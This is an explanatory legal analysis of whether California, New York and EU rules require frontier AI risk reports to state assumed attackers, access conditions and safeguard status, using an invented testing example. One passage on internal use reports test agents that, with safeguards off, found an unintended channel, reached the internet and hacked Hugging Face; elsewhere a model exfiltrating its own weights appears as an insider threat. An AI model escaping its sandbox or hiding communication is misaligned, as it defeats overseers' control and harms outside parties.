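# Legal requirements to disclose assumptions in frontier AI risk reports

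## What is an assumption in a risk report, and which laws are at issue?

In a frontier AI risk report, the developer of a very capable AI model describes the large-scale harm the model could help cause, the tests the developer ran to assess that risk, and the protections around the model. The leading developers began publishing their safety practices voluntarily. California has required risk reporting since 1 January 2026, and New York will require it from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce a broader class of risks, and many of these providers have signed an official Code of Practice that helps them show compliance.

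A risk report usually reaches a finding, such as that a model poses a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The finding depends on assumptions about who is trying to make the weapon, how they get access to the model, and which protections they face. Changing any of these assumptions can change the finding, even for the same model. The wording of the two state statutes and the EU's rules determines whether developers must disclose these assumptions, to whom, and in how much detail.

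### Attacker, access and safeguards

The *assumed attacker* is the person or group that a risk assessment supposes will misuse or steal the model, including their skill, money and time. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "non-state external threats" as attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation, and who start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation. A model protected against these attackers could still be stolen by a state intelligence service or one of the company's own employees, so calling a model "secure" without describing the assumed attacker tells a reader very little.

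*Access conditions* are how the assumed attacker reaches the model and what the attacker can do with it. Most people use a model through an app, while programmers use an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let anyone download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds, and a thief might steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. Access conditions also include tools, computing power and the right to fine-tune the model (to train it further on data of one's own choosing). An attacker with the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot suspend the attacker's account or monitor conversations. Samwald and colleagues count access to tools and computing power, and the developer's release strategy, among the possible sources of systemic risk.

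*Safeguard status* means which protections were on or off when the developer tested the model. These protections include refusal training (which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests), filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Testers can learn what the model is able to do by turning the safeguards off, and what a user can get out of it by leaving them on. In the Code, "model" generally covers several versions, including the most advanced version with few or no protections.

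Every such measurement also depends on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, for example through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation is likely to record too low a score.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests one model on 40 tasks related to weapons development and counts how many tasks each kind of user completes. The figures below are invented.

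| Assumed attacker | Access conditions | Safeguard status | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Public app | On | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| The same novice | Version without safeguards | Off | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Skilled team | Weights, which the team has fine-tuned | Removed by the team | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |

The developer then publishes a report with the headline "low risk", which in this table fits only the novice on the public app. Removing the safeguards raises the same novice's count by 19 tasks, although the model's knowledge is unchanged. A reader who sees only the headline could easily conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, and would then have no reason to ask how well the safeguards work, even though the low rating depends on them. If people learn to get past the safeguards with prompts, the novice's result rises from 3 towards 22, and if someone steals the weights,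 the relevant figure is 27.

The gap between 22 and 27 is harder to interpret. The skilled team differs from the novice in both expertise and access, so either could explain the five extra tasks. The table also has no row for a skilled team attacking the public app with its safeguards on. Such a team might do no better than the novice, or it might bypass the filters in an afternoon.

"Low risk" may still be correct. The developer may believe, with good reason, that novices on the app vastly outnumber everyone else and that no outsider will reach the weights. But those are assumptions too, and a reader can judge them only if the developer writes them down. Leaving out assumptions can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A headline of "27 of 40" would cause needless alarm about a model whose weights are very well guarded. The scores also need a baseline. If the novice could complete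 2 of the tasks with a search engine alone, a score of 3 on the app shows almost no added danger.

### The three legal texts

California's statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on their websites when they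 deploy a new frontier model, but only large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries covering risks from a developer's internal use of its own models.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Information already available elsewhere in much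 the same form does not count, which is why the search-engine baseline matters legally. The definition also affects which attacker to assume. Someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon is plainly relevant, but a hacker who closely directs the model throughout a cyberattack seems to fall outside the wording.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is also a statute and applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise that followed replaced much of the original wording with California's but kept several of New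 York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk essentially as California's law does. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. As in California, the transparency reports are public. The confidential summaries on internal use go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the rulemaking power among the notable differences from California's law.

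The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary document that accompanies it. The Act is a regulation, which means it applies directly in every member state. Its Article 55 places duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

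The Code of Practice is the voluntary document. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time they place a model on the market. They have up to 15 more business days if they supply an interim report and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. The AI Office sees the full text, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so an assumption could be disclosed to the AI Office but never to outside researchers.

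### A statute and a code that supports one

A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree to it. Signing the EU Code, by contrast, is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) confirms that signatories may withdraw at any time. A provider that does not sign, or that withdraws, must still meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act and show by other means that it does so, for instance with an analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

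The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code's opening objectives include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the Act either. If only the Code required providers to state the assumed attacker, that requirement would therefore bind non-signatories at most indirectly, through whatever the AI Office accepts as an equivalent. This matters because not every large developer has signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter alone, but does not list Meta.

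### The origin of SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It was aimed at models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a bill to make developers set up good governance programs at the outset. Newsom vetoed it and in September 2024 convened a group of experts instead, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach but did not endorse any particular bill.

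Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations* that he would build SB 53 around those recommendations. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and moved assessments of internal use out of public view. Dropping the audits matters most here because an auditor could have asked for assumptions that a developer left out of its published report.

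In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators declared that some developers were not reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that the government and the public needed "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York's legislators adopted almost the same sentence, with "disclosures" in place of "reporting". These findings impose no duty on developers, but they are the legislatures' own account of what the laws are for, so it is fair to judge the operative clauses against them.

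How demanding the standard is depends on what "standardized" means. It could mean only that every developer reports under the same headings, or that every developer also gives the same particulars under each heading, so that readers can compare models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw little of the second kind of standardization in SB 53, which it said "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Two developers could then test identical models on the 40 invented tasks, one with the safeguards on and the other with them off, and report scores of 3 and 22 under the same heading. Both scores would be accurate, but anyone who compared them would wrongly conclude that one model was far more dangerous than the other.

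## What do California and New York require a report to say?

California and New York list the contents of a transparency report in almost the same words. California's list is in section 22757.12(c) of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is in section 1421(3) of its General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Neither list includes an assumed attacker, access conditions or safeguard status. A large developer may still have to reveal some of its assumptions indirectly, chiefly because each statute requires it to follow its own frontier AI framework.

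### The transparency report, item by item

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include seven items, and large ones must include four more.

| Item | Who must give it | What it could reveal about assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | All | Nothing |
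| A way for people to contact the developer | All | Nothing, though a reader could use it to ask |
| Release date | All | Nothing |
| Languages the model supports | All | Where safeguards need to work, but not whether anyone tested them there |
| Kinds of output, such as text or images | All | Very little |
| Intended uses | All | The customers the developer expects |
| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | All | Some access conditions |
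| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large | Whatever the developer chooses to include |
| Summary of the results | Large | Possibly scores, with or without the test conditions |
| Summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | Large | Whether outsiders took part |
| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large | Safeguards, if the framework calls for them |

Both statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Launching a chat app and releasing downloadable weights therefore require the same report, and the developer doesn't have to state in it which one it is doing. People will know whether the weights are downloadable, but they may not know whether the developer tested the model as someone with the weights would use it.

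Each large developer also decides, in its framework, how much a model must change before it needs a new report. A developer that loosened a filter outside the model could reasonably conclude that the model had not changed. The novice in the invented example might then complete far more than 3 of the 40 tasks on the public app, and the developer would not issue a new report to warn readers that the old rating was no longer true.

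Almost all the information about risk comes from the four items for large developers, and the statutes require only "summaries" for these. Neither statute defines "summary" or "assessment", or sets a minimum length. A developer can meet the requirement within a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a model.

The list has separate items for assessments and their results, which could support an argument for fuller disclosure. If "low risk" were enough to summarize an assessment, the item for results would add nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. A summary of an assessment should therefore include something about how the developer carried it out. This argument is sound, but it supports only limited disclosure. For example, "We ran 40 tasks related to weapons development" describes an assessment but omits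 who attempted the tasks and which protections they faced.

Under California's statute, a developer is also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer could cite this clause to justify not printing the safeguard status beside each score, even if every competitor did. New York's legislators copied most of the surrounding text but left the clause out. The omission does not oblige developers in New York to follow best practice, but they cannot cite the clause in their defense.

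The item on third-party evaluators also requires little detail. "Two outside firms tested the model for a week" would probably satisfy it. The developer need not say whether those firms had a version without refusal training or could fine-tune the model, though a reader would learn more from knowing either.

### Uses and restrictions

The description of intended uses covers the customers a developer hopes for, so it leaves out the attacker the developer assumes, such as someone building a weapon.

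Restrictions are more informative, because a ban on fine-tuning or an identity check is an access condition. But attackers may break the rules, and a line in the terms of service forbidding weapons work doesn't show whether a filter would stop anyone who tried it. The item also covers only "generally applicable" restrictions. If a developer gives vetted security researchers a version with weaker filters, that arrangement probably isn't covered, so the public list would describe stricter conditions than some users face.

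### What a framework can commit a developer to

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model. The framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties". Neither statute describes potential attackers more specifically than that. The phrase could mean anyone from a disgruntled employee to a foreign intelligence service, and the developer does not have to say which of them it has prepared for.

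A useful threshold is hard to write without assuming some attacker, because a capability is dangerous only if someone can use it to do harm. Suppose the developer in the invented example writes in its framework that a model crosses the weapons threshold if a novice, working with the safeguards off, can complete more than 20 of the 40 tasks. The developer has then publicly specified the attacker and the state of the safeguards, and the law requires it to test under those conditions. Its transparency report must summarize the assessments it conducted under the framework. Even if that report contains only the words "low risk", a reader can look up the assumptions in the framework, and the developer risks a fine if it ran an easier test instead. The novice's score of 22 without safeguards would also cross the threshold, so the developer would have to apply the mitigations its framework prescribes.

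All of this depends on what the developer chose to write in its framework. A promise to "evaluate models against relevant threat scenarios" commits it to almost nothing. Because precise promises are easier to break, a cautious lawyer may well advise against them, so a duty meant to make developers keep their promises could encourage vaguer frameworks.

Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They have 30 days to publish any material modification and a justification for it. A developer could apparently relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed version, and publish the new framework a few weeks later. Until then, readers of the transparency report would be looking up its assumptions in a framework that no longer applied.

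Technical standards could also create a duty to disclose assumptions. The framework has to cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body recommended stating safeguard status beside every test score, a developer that wrote this into its framework would be bound to do it. Another developer could cover the same standard by explaining why it had decided not to adopt it.

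### Assumptions inside the definition of catastrophic risk

The risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk as the statutes define it, and the definition settles some assumptions before a developer begins testing.

A risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the help. It could be a novice whom the model guides through every step, or a trained virologist who needs one hard problem solved. Testing the model with one of these people reveals little about how much it would help the other. The developer can test with either or both, and doesn't have to record the choice in the summary.

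The exclusion for publicly available information applies only where the information comes "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can discount help that a textbook or search engine would also provide, but not help that a rival's chatbot would also provide. In the invented example, the novice might manage 2 tasks with a search engine and 22 with the unprotected model. If a rival's model also brought the novice to 22, the legal baseline would still be 2. The public version must also be in a "substantially similar form", which is more open to dispute. A model that combines scattered facts from fifty papers into one working procedure has arguably produced something new, even though each fact was public. A developer that reads the exclusion broadly will find less risk than one that reads it narrowly, and readers cannot tell which reading a developer used unless it publishes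 its baseline.

Cyberattacks and crimes such as theft count only if they happen without meaningful human oversight, so the assumed attacker is nearly the model itself. A cyberattack that a hacker closely directs seems to fall outside the definition, even if it disables a hospital network and kills more than 50 people.

The harder case is someone who gives an AI agent a target in the evening and checks the results in the morning. Neither statute contains a test for whether choosing the target counts as meaningful supervision. Agents now routinely work for hours unattended, so how a developer answers this question could determine whether most of its cyber results belong in the transparency report.

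The limit to a "single incident" raises a similar problem, because the statutes do not define that term either. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the $2 billion in total losses would pass the $1 billion mark only if the thefts counted as a single incident.

Other parts of the definition are broad. It covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use and deployment, so a developer assessing catastrophic risk cannot ignore the theft of model weights from its servers. It also includes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, such as an attacker's tools, if the model materially contributed. But the transparency report does not have to explain how the developer resolved any of these questions. A developer could accurately report that it found no catastrophic risk from a model that makes a skilled human hacker far more dangerous.

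### The shortest summary that would comply

A large developer with the test results from the invented example could probably cover the weapons part of its assessment in four sentences:

> We tested the model for catastrophic risk under our framework, using 40 weapons-related tasks. The risk is low. No outside evaluators took part. Managers reviewed the results before release.

That is 29 words, with one sentence for each of the four summaries. The developer would still have to supply the seven basic items, such as the release date and languages, and describe any other steps its framework required.

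Two developers could publish the same 29 words after very different assessments. One might have tested only the novice on the public app and recorded 3 of 40. The other might also have given a skilled team the weights, recorded 27 of 40, and judged that nobody would ever steal the weights. The public would see no difference, although the second developer knows much more about its model.

A strict official might object that "low" is the developer's conclusion from its results, not a summary of them. This is a fair reading, and the developer could answer it by adding "a novice completed 3 of 40 tasks." Readers would then happen to learn that the attacker was a novice, but they still wouldn't know that the safeguards were on. The official could also ask whether "the risk is low" is misleading without its conditions, which falls under the separate ban on false and misleading statements.

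### Redacting an assumption and leaving it out

Both statutes allow developers to redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

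These rules apply only to information that the developer wrote into the document. If a developer writes that its "low risk" rating assumes an attacker with a budget below a certain figure, and then redacts the figure, it has to tell readers that it withheld something, give its reason and keep the original. If it never mentions a budget, it has none of these duties. The rules therefore put a heavier burden on a developer that records its assumptions and hides one than on a developer that records none, which gives developers an incentive to leave assumptions out.

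Some redactions would be justified. Explaining exactly how testers got around a filter, for example, could help an attacker do the same. But an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing only that the safeguards were off during a test, so the redaction clause would rarely justify hiding that. However, the developer makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and neither statute requires an official to approve redactions beforehand or the developer to routinely send the state the unredacted original.

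### Confidential summaries on internal use

A developer does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because it has not deployed the model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. According to the article, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessment of that model that assumed the safeguards were on would not have described the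 conditions of this test.

Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Neither statute lists anything the summary must contain, so the content rule is even looser than the one for the public report. The word "any" suggests that a developer that carried out no assessment in a quarter has nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal risks.

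A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule for these summaries by informing the state in writing. In New York, the new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the schedule, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). The office could therefore ask for something in return, such as a list of test conditions.

New York's office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. California's clause on sharing covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention these summaries.

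Neither state intends the public to see these documents, and both exempt them from public records law. However, New York's exemption refers to section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This appears to be a drafting error. California has its equivalent duty in the same section as the transparency report, and New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty without updating the reference. Researchers will have to rely on officials to notice missing assumptions. From 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, which can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. The office could at least use it to tell them, without naming companies, if the summaries leave out test conditions.

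### What New York adds

New York requires almost the same contents in a transparency report as California does. Its additions concern the framework, registration and rulemaking power. The client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes parts of New York's law as a "marked departure", even though the final version moved closer to California's.

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. "We set thresholds for biological risk and test against them" might pass as a description of an approach, but it is not a detailed account of how the developer handles the risk. A detailed description of how a developer assesses its thresholds should arguably include whether safeguards are switched off when testing a model's capabilities,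 because that is one of the first decisions in designing such a test. It should arguably also include how skilled the developer assumes the model's users to be.

This is the best textual argument that either state's law already requires developers to disclose assumptions, but no court has interpreted the phrase, and the words "in detail" apply only to the framework. A framework describes a developer's general method, perhaps months before a particular model exists, while the report on that model is still a set of summaries in both states. However, most large developers will probably prefer to publish one framework for both states, in which case Californians would benefit from New York's wording.

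New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, under section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. They also share the cost of running the office.

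None of this concerns risk assumptions, but the section adds that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would let the office ask about safeguard status on the registration form. A developer could argue, probably more persuasively, that the phrase is limited to the section's subject, which is the company's identity and ownership, and that a form renewed every two years is an odd place for facts about individual models.

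Section 1429 is a more natural basis for such a requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may adopt rules to implement the statute "as needed" and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would serve safety and transparency. A rule requiring every summary to state the assumed attacker, the access conditions and the safeguard status would fit that purpose well. Because the section mentions publication, the office could require developers to give this information to the public as well as the state.

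The verb "consider" could mean that the office may impose new requirements, or only that it may think about them and perhaps recommend them to the legislature. The first reading is more plausible, because the sentence appears in a section on rulemaking and another section already requires the office to recommend changes to the statute. A developer that disliked a new rule would no doubt still argue for the second. The section's examples are modest. One is sending frameworks to the office, which shows that the statute requires developers only to publish them.

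SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power to add to the list. It lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. Beginning in January 2027, it also requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Neither provision covers the contents of a transparency report, so the legislature would have to pass another law to add assumptions to California's list.

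### The version New York replaced

The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, required a "safety and security protocol" instead of a frontier AI framework. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those tests had to consider whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. These conditions, which the bill itself set, mostly concern the access someone has to the model. The protocol also had to describe protections against unauthorized access and misuse, including by "sophisticated actors", which set at least a rough skill level for the assumed attacker.

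The bill had stricter record-keeping requirements. A developer had to record, as far as reasonably possible, its specific tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

A requirement of this kind covers assumptions without naming any. To replicate the score of 3 out of 40 in the invented example, a tester would need to know that a novice attempted the tasks on the public app with the safeguards on. A tester who wrongly assumed the safeguards were off would get something like 22 and conclude that the developer had made a mistake. The records would also need to cover elicitation, since a tester with better prompts might get a higher score from the same model.

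The March 2026 amendment removed all of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the entire first article and replaces it. The repeal takes effect on the same day as the original would have, so no developer will ever have to follow the first version. Hochul had objected that the first version was not specific enough, by which she meant that it did not set out developers' duties clearly enough. Her objection did not concern how much detail developers' records should give people trying to replicate their tests, so it was compatible with removing the clause that demanded the most specific information about tests.

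The public lost less than this comparison might suggest, because developers would have kept the test records in their own files. The first version also did not require the short assessment summaries that a large developer must now publish for each model. However, the replacement removed the detailed records that an investigator could have used to check those summaries.

Some of the change was also just in terminology. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a lawyer named Borgia, who sees many conceptual similarities between the protocol and the new framework, and thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. Borgia may be right about the two documents, but the new framework does not require keeping records that would allow replication.

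### Whether New York has used its rulemaking power

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), had proposed any rules. It was still getting started. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither article mentions a proposed rule, but press coverage is imperfect evidence because New York's agencies give formal notice of their proposals in the *State Register*, a weekly official bulletin that reporters can easily overlook.

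An early rule is unlikely in any case. The section granting the power takes effect only on 1 January 2027, with the rest of the law, and New York normally allows the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. Unless the office used an emergency procedure, a rule it proposed on the first day could not bind anyone before March. The statutory list has also stayed the same. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), which its publisher checked on 24 October, still gives 3 April as the date of the last update.

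There are reasons to expect rules eventually. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The state is also setting up a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its reviewers will soon notice if a framework omits attackers. Until the office makes a rule, though, they may be able to do little more than ask about the omission. The statute requires each large developer to name a contact for "receiving inquiries" from the office but does not require that person to answer them.

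## What does the EU Code of Practice require a report to say?

A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must tell the AI Office far more about its tests than either state requires it to publish. Its Model Report must include all test results that help explain the systemic risks, describe how the developer ran and scored the tests, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model's capabilities fully elicited. A signatory would find it hard to omit safeguard status, almost as hard to omit access conditions, and easier to omit the assumed attacker. Signatories must specify which potential thieves they protect a model's weights from, but no clause expressly requires them to describe the people they expect to misuse the model.

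### Who might misuse the model

The Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to consider attackers well before they write a report. They must develop *systemic risk scenarios*, which describe how a risk might become real, and then model the pathways that lead to harm. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risks they must consider include a model significantly lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the damage those actors could do. Lower barriers mainly help novices, while greater damage may depend on helping experts, so a signatory that tested its model only with novices would miss part of the risk the Code describes.

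The scenarios also set a minimum standard for testing, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If a scenario involves a criminal group that can fine-tune the model, the testers must be able to fine-tune it at least as well. A scenario about someone who only types questions into an app would set a much lower minimum. But the appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, so a signatory can't justify weaker testing by choosing a scenario with a less capable attacker.

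The Code is less clear about what the signatory must write down about this attacker. The AI Office will learn about the attacker mainly from the results of the risk modeling and the account of how testers elicited the model, both listed in Measure 7.3. Either could reveal a lot or almost nothing. One developer might report that three biology graduates with €50,000 could complete most of the steps towards a weapon, while another might report only that "low-resource actors" are the main concern. If an account of elicitation mentions 200 hours of prompt-writing and some fine-tuning, officials could infer how capable an attacker the test represents, but not whether the developer expects anyone more capable.

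There is a good argument that the Code already requires more. Measure 7.3 calls for the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", and the glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum. Readers can't properly understand a finding of "low risk" without knowing which attackers the developer had in mind. A signatory must also explain its "assumptions about how the model would be used", and the glossary defines use as covering "other actors" as well as the signatory, which includes someone building a weapon. However, that item also mentions integration into AI systems, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of customers and their products.

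The Code's recitals make the level of detail proportionate to the risk, so a signatory could argue that a low-risk model needs only a brief description. This argument is rather circular, since officials would need the omitted detail to check that the risk is low.

### Who might steal it

The rules on theft are more explicit. Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors a developer means to protect against. These must include the ten-person teams that the glossary calls "non-state external threats". Such a team has a budget of up to €1 million, or €25,000 per person per month over a four-month operation. That would pay for a skilled criminal gang but is far less than a major intelligence agency could spend. The definition covers hostile operations against an organization and is not a benchmark for misuse, since a terrorist could ask the public app for help without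 a team or that budget.

The Security Goal must also cover insiders. The glossary's examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and an AI model that copies out its own weights. A signatory must also specify any "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code does not mention foreign governments here. A developer could decide that no government would think its model worth attacking and leave governments off its list, but the AI Office would see the omission and could ask about it.

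In the Model Report, the signatory must describe the Security Goal, all its security measures and how those measures meet the Goal. It must also say how far the measures follow relevant standards or guidance, such as the research organization RAND's report on securing model weights. If an independent party has reviewed the signatory's security and a report of the review is available, the signatory must provide that report as far as confidentiality allows.

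Some models need no Security Goal. Commitment 6, which contains the security rules, does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with downloadable weights, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. The Code doesn't specify whether the model has to be inferior in every respect. A model that is worse than an open-weight model at coding but better at virology might still be worth stealing, and its developer could argue that it did not have to say who might steal the model.

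### How people reach the model

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory must describe the versions of a model that it makes available or that are in use, including how their protections and risks differ. This would include a version with weaker filters for vetted security researchers. The signatory must also describe past and expected uses of the model, including its use to develop or oversee other models.

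A Model Report might still describe a version of a model without testing it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk had largely focused on standard external releases and had less consistently covered programs that give trusted users special access. A report might therefore mention that approved biologists get a version with fewer refusals, but include no test of what a dishonest biologist could do with it.

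The Code requires tests to match a model's expected use. Under Appendix 3.2, testers must give the model equivalent tools and *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it, for example, work through a long task in steps. They should base these on the products the developer plans or is considering, and on known uses of similar models. The European Commission, in its answers to common questions about the AI Act, lists this passage among those that cover AI agents. A developer that sold its model as an agent with web access but tested it only as a chatbot would therefore not meet this requirement.

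Measure 7.3 also requires signatories to explain their assumptions and uncertainties about how the model would be used and integrated into other systems. For example, a developer that assumes no customer will connect its model to automated laboratory equipment would have to tell the AI Office about that assumption and any doubts it has. This requirement is the only item in the contents of a Model Report that explicitly mentions assumptions, and it comes close to a direct duty to disclose access conditions. It does not mention an attacker's computing power or ability to fine-tune, so officials would have to look for those in the account of elicitation.

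The report must also describe the access and resources that testers had. Under Appendix 3.4, adequate access and resources include, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest protections and enough computing power, staff and time. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is listed as appropriate. If outside firms had tested the model for only a week, officials could compare that with the 20-day benchmark. The developer would also have to describe the firms' access, unless the firms sent their own description directly to the AI Office at the same time as the report.

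### Safeguards on and off

Under Measure 7.3(1)(d), the most important requirement on safeguard status, a signatory must compare the systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". To satisfy this in the invented example, the developer would need both the novice's score of 3 and something like the score of 22 recorded without safeguards.

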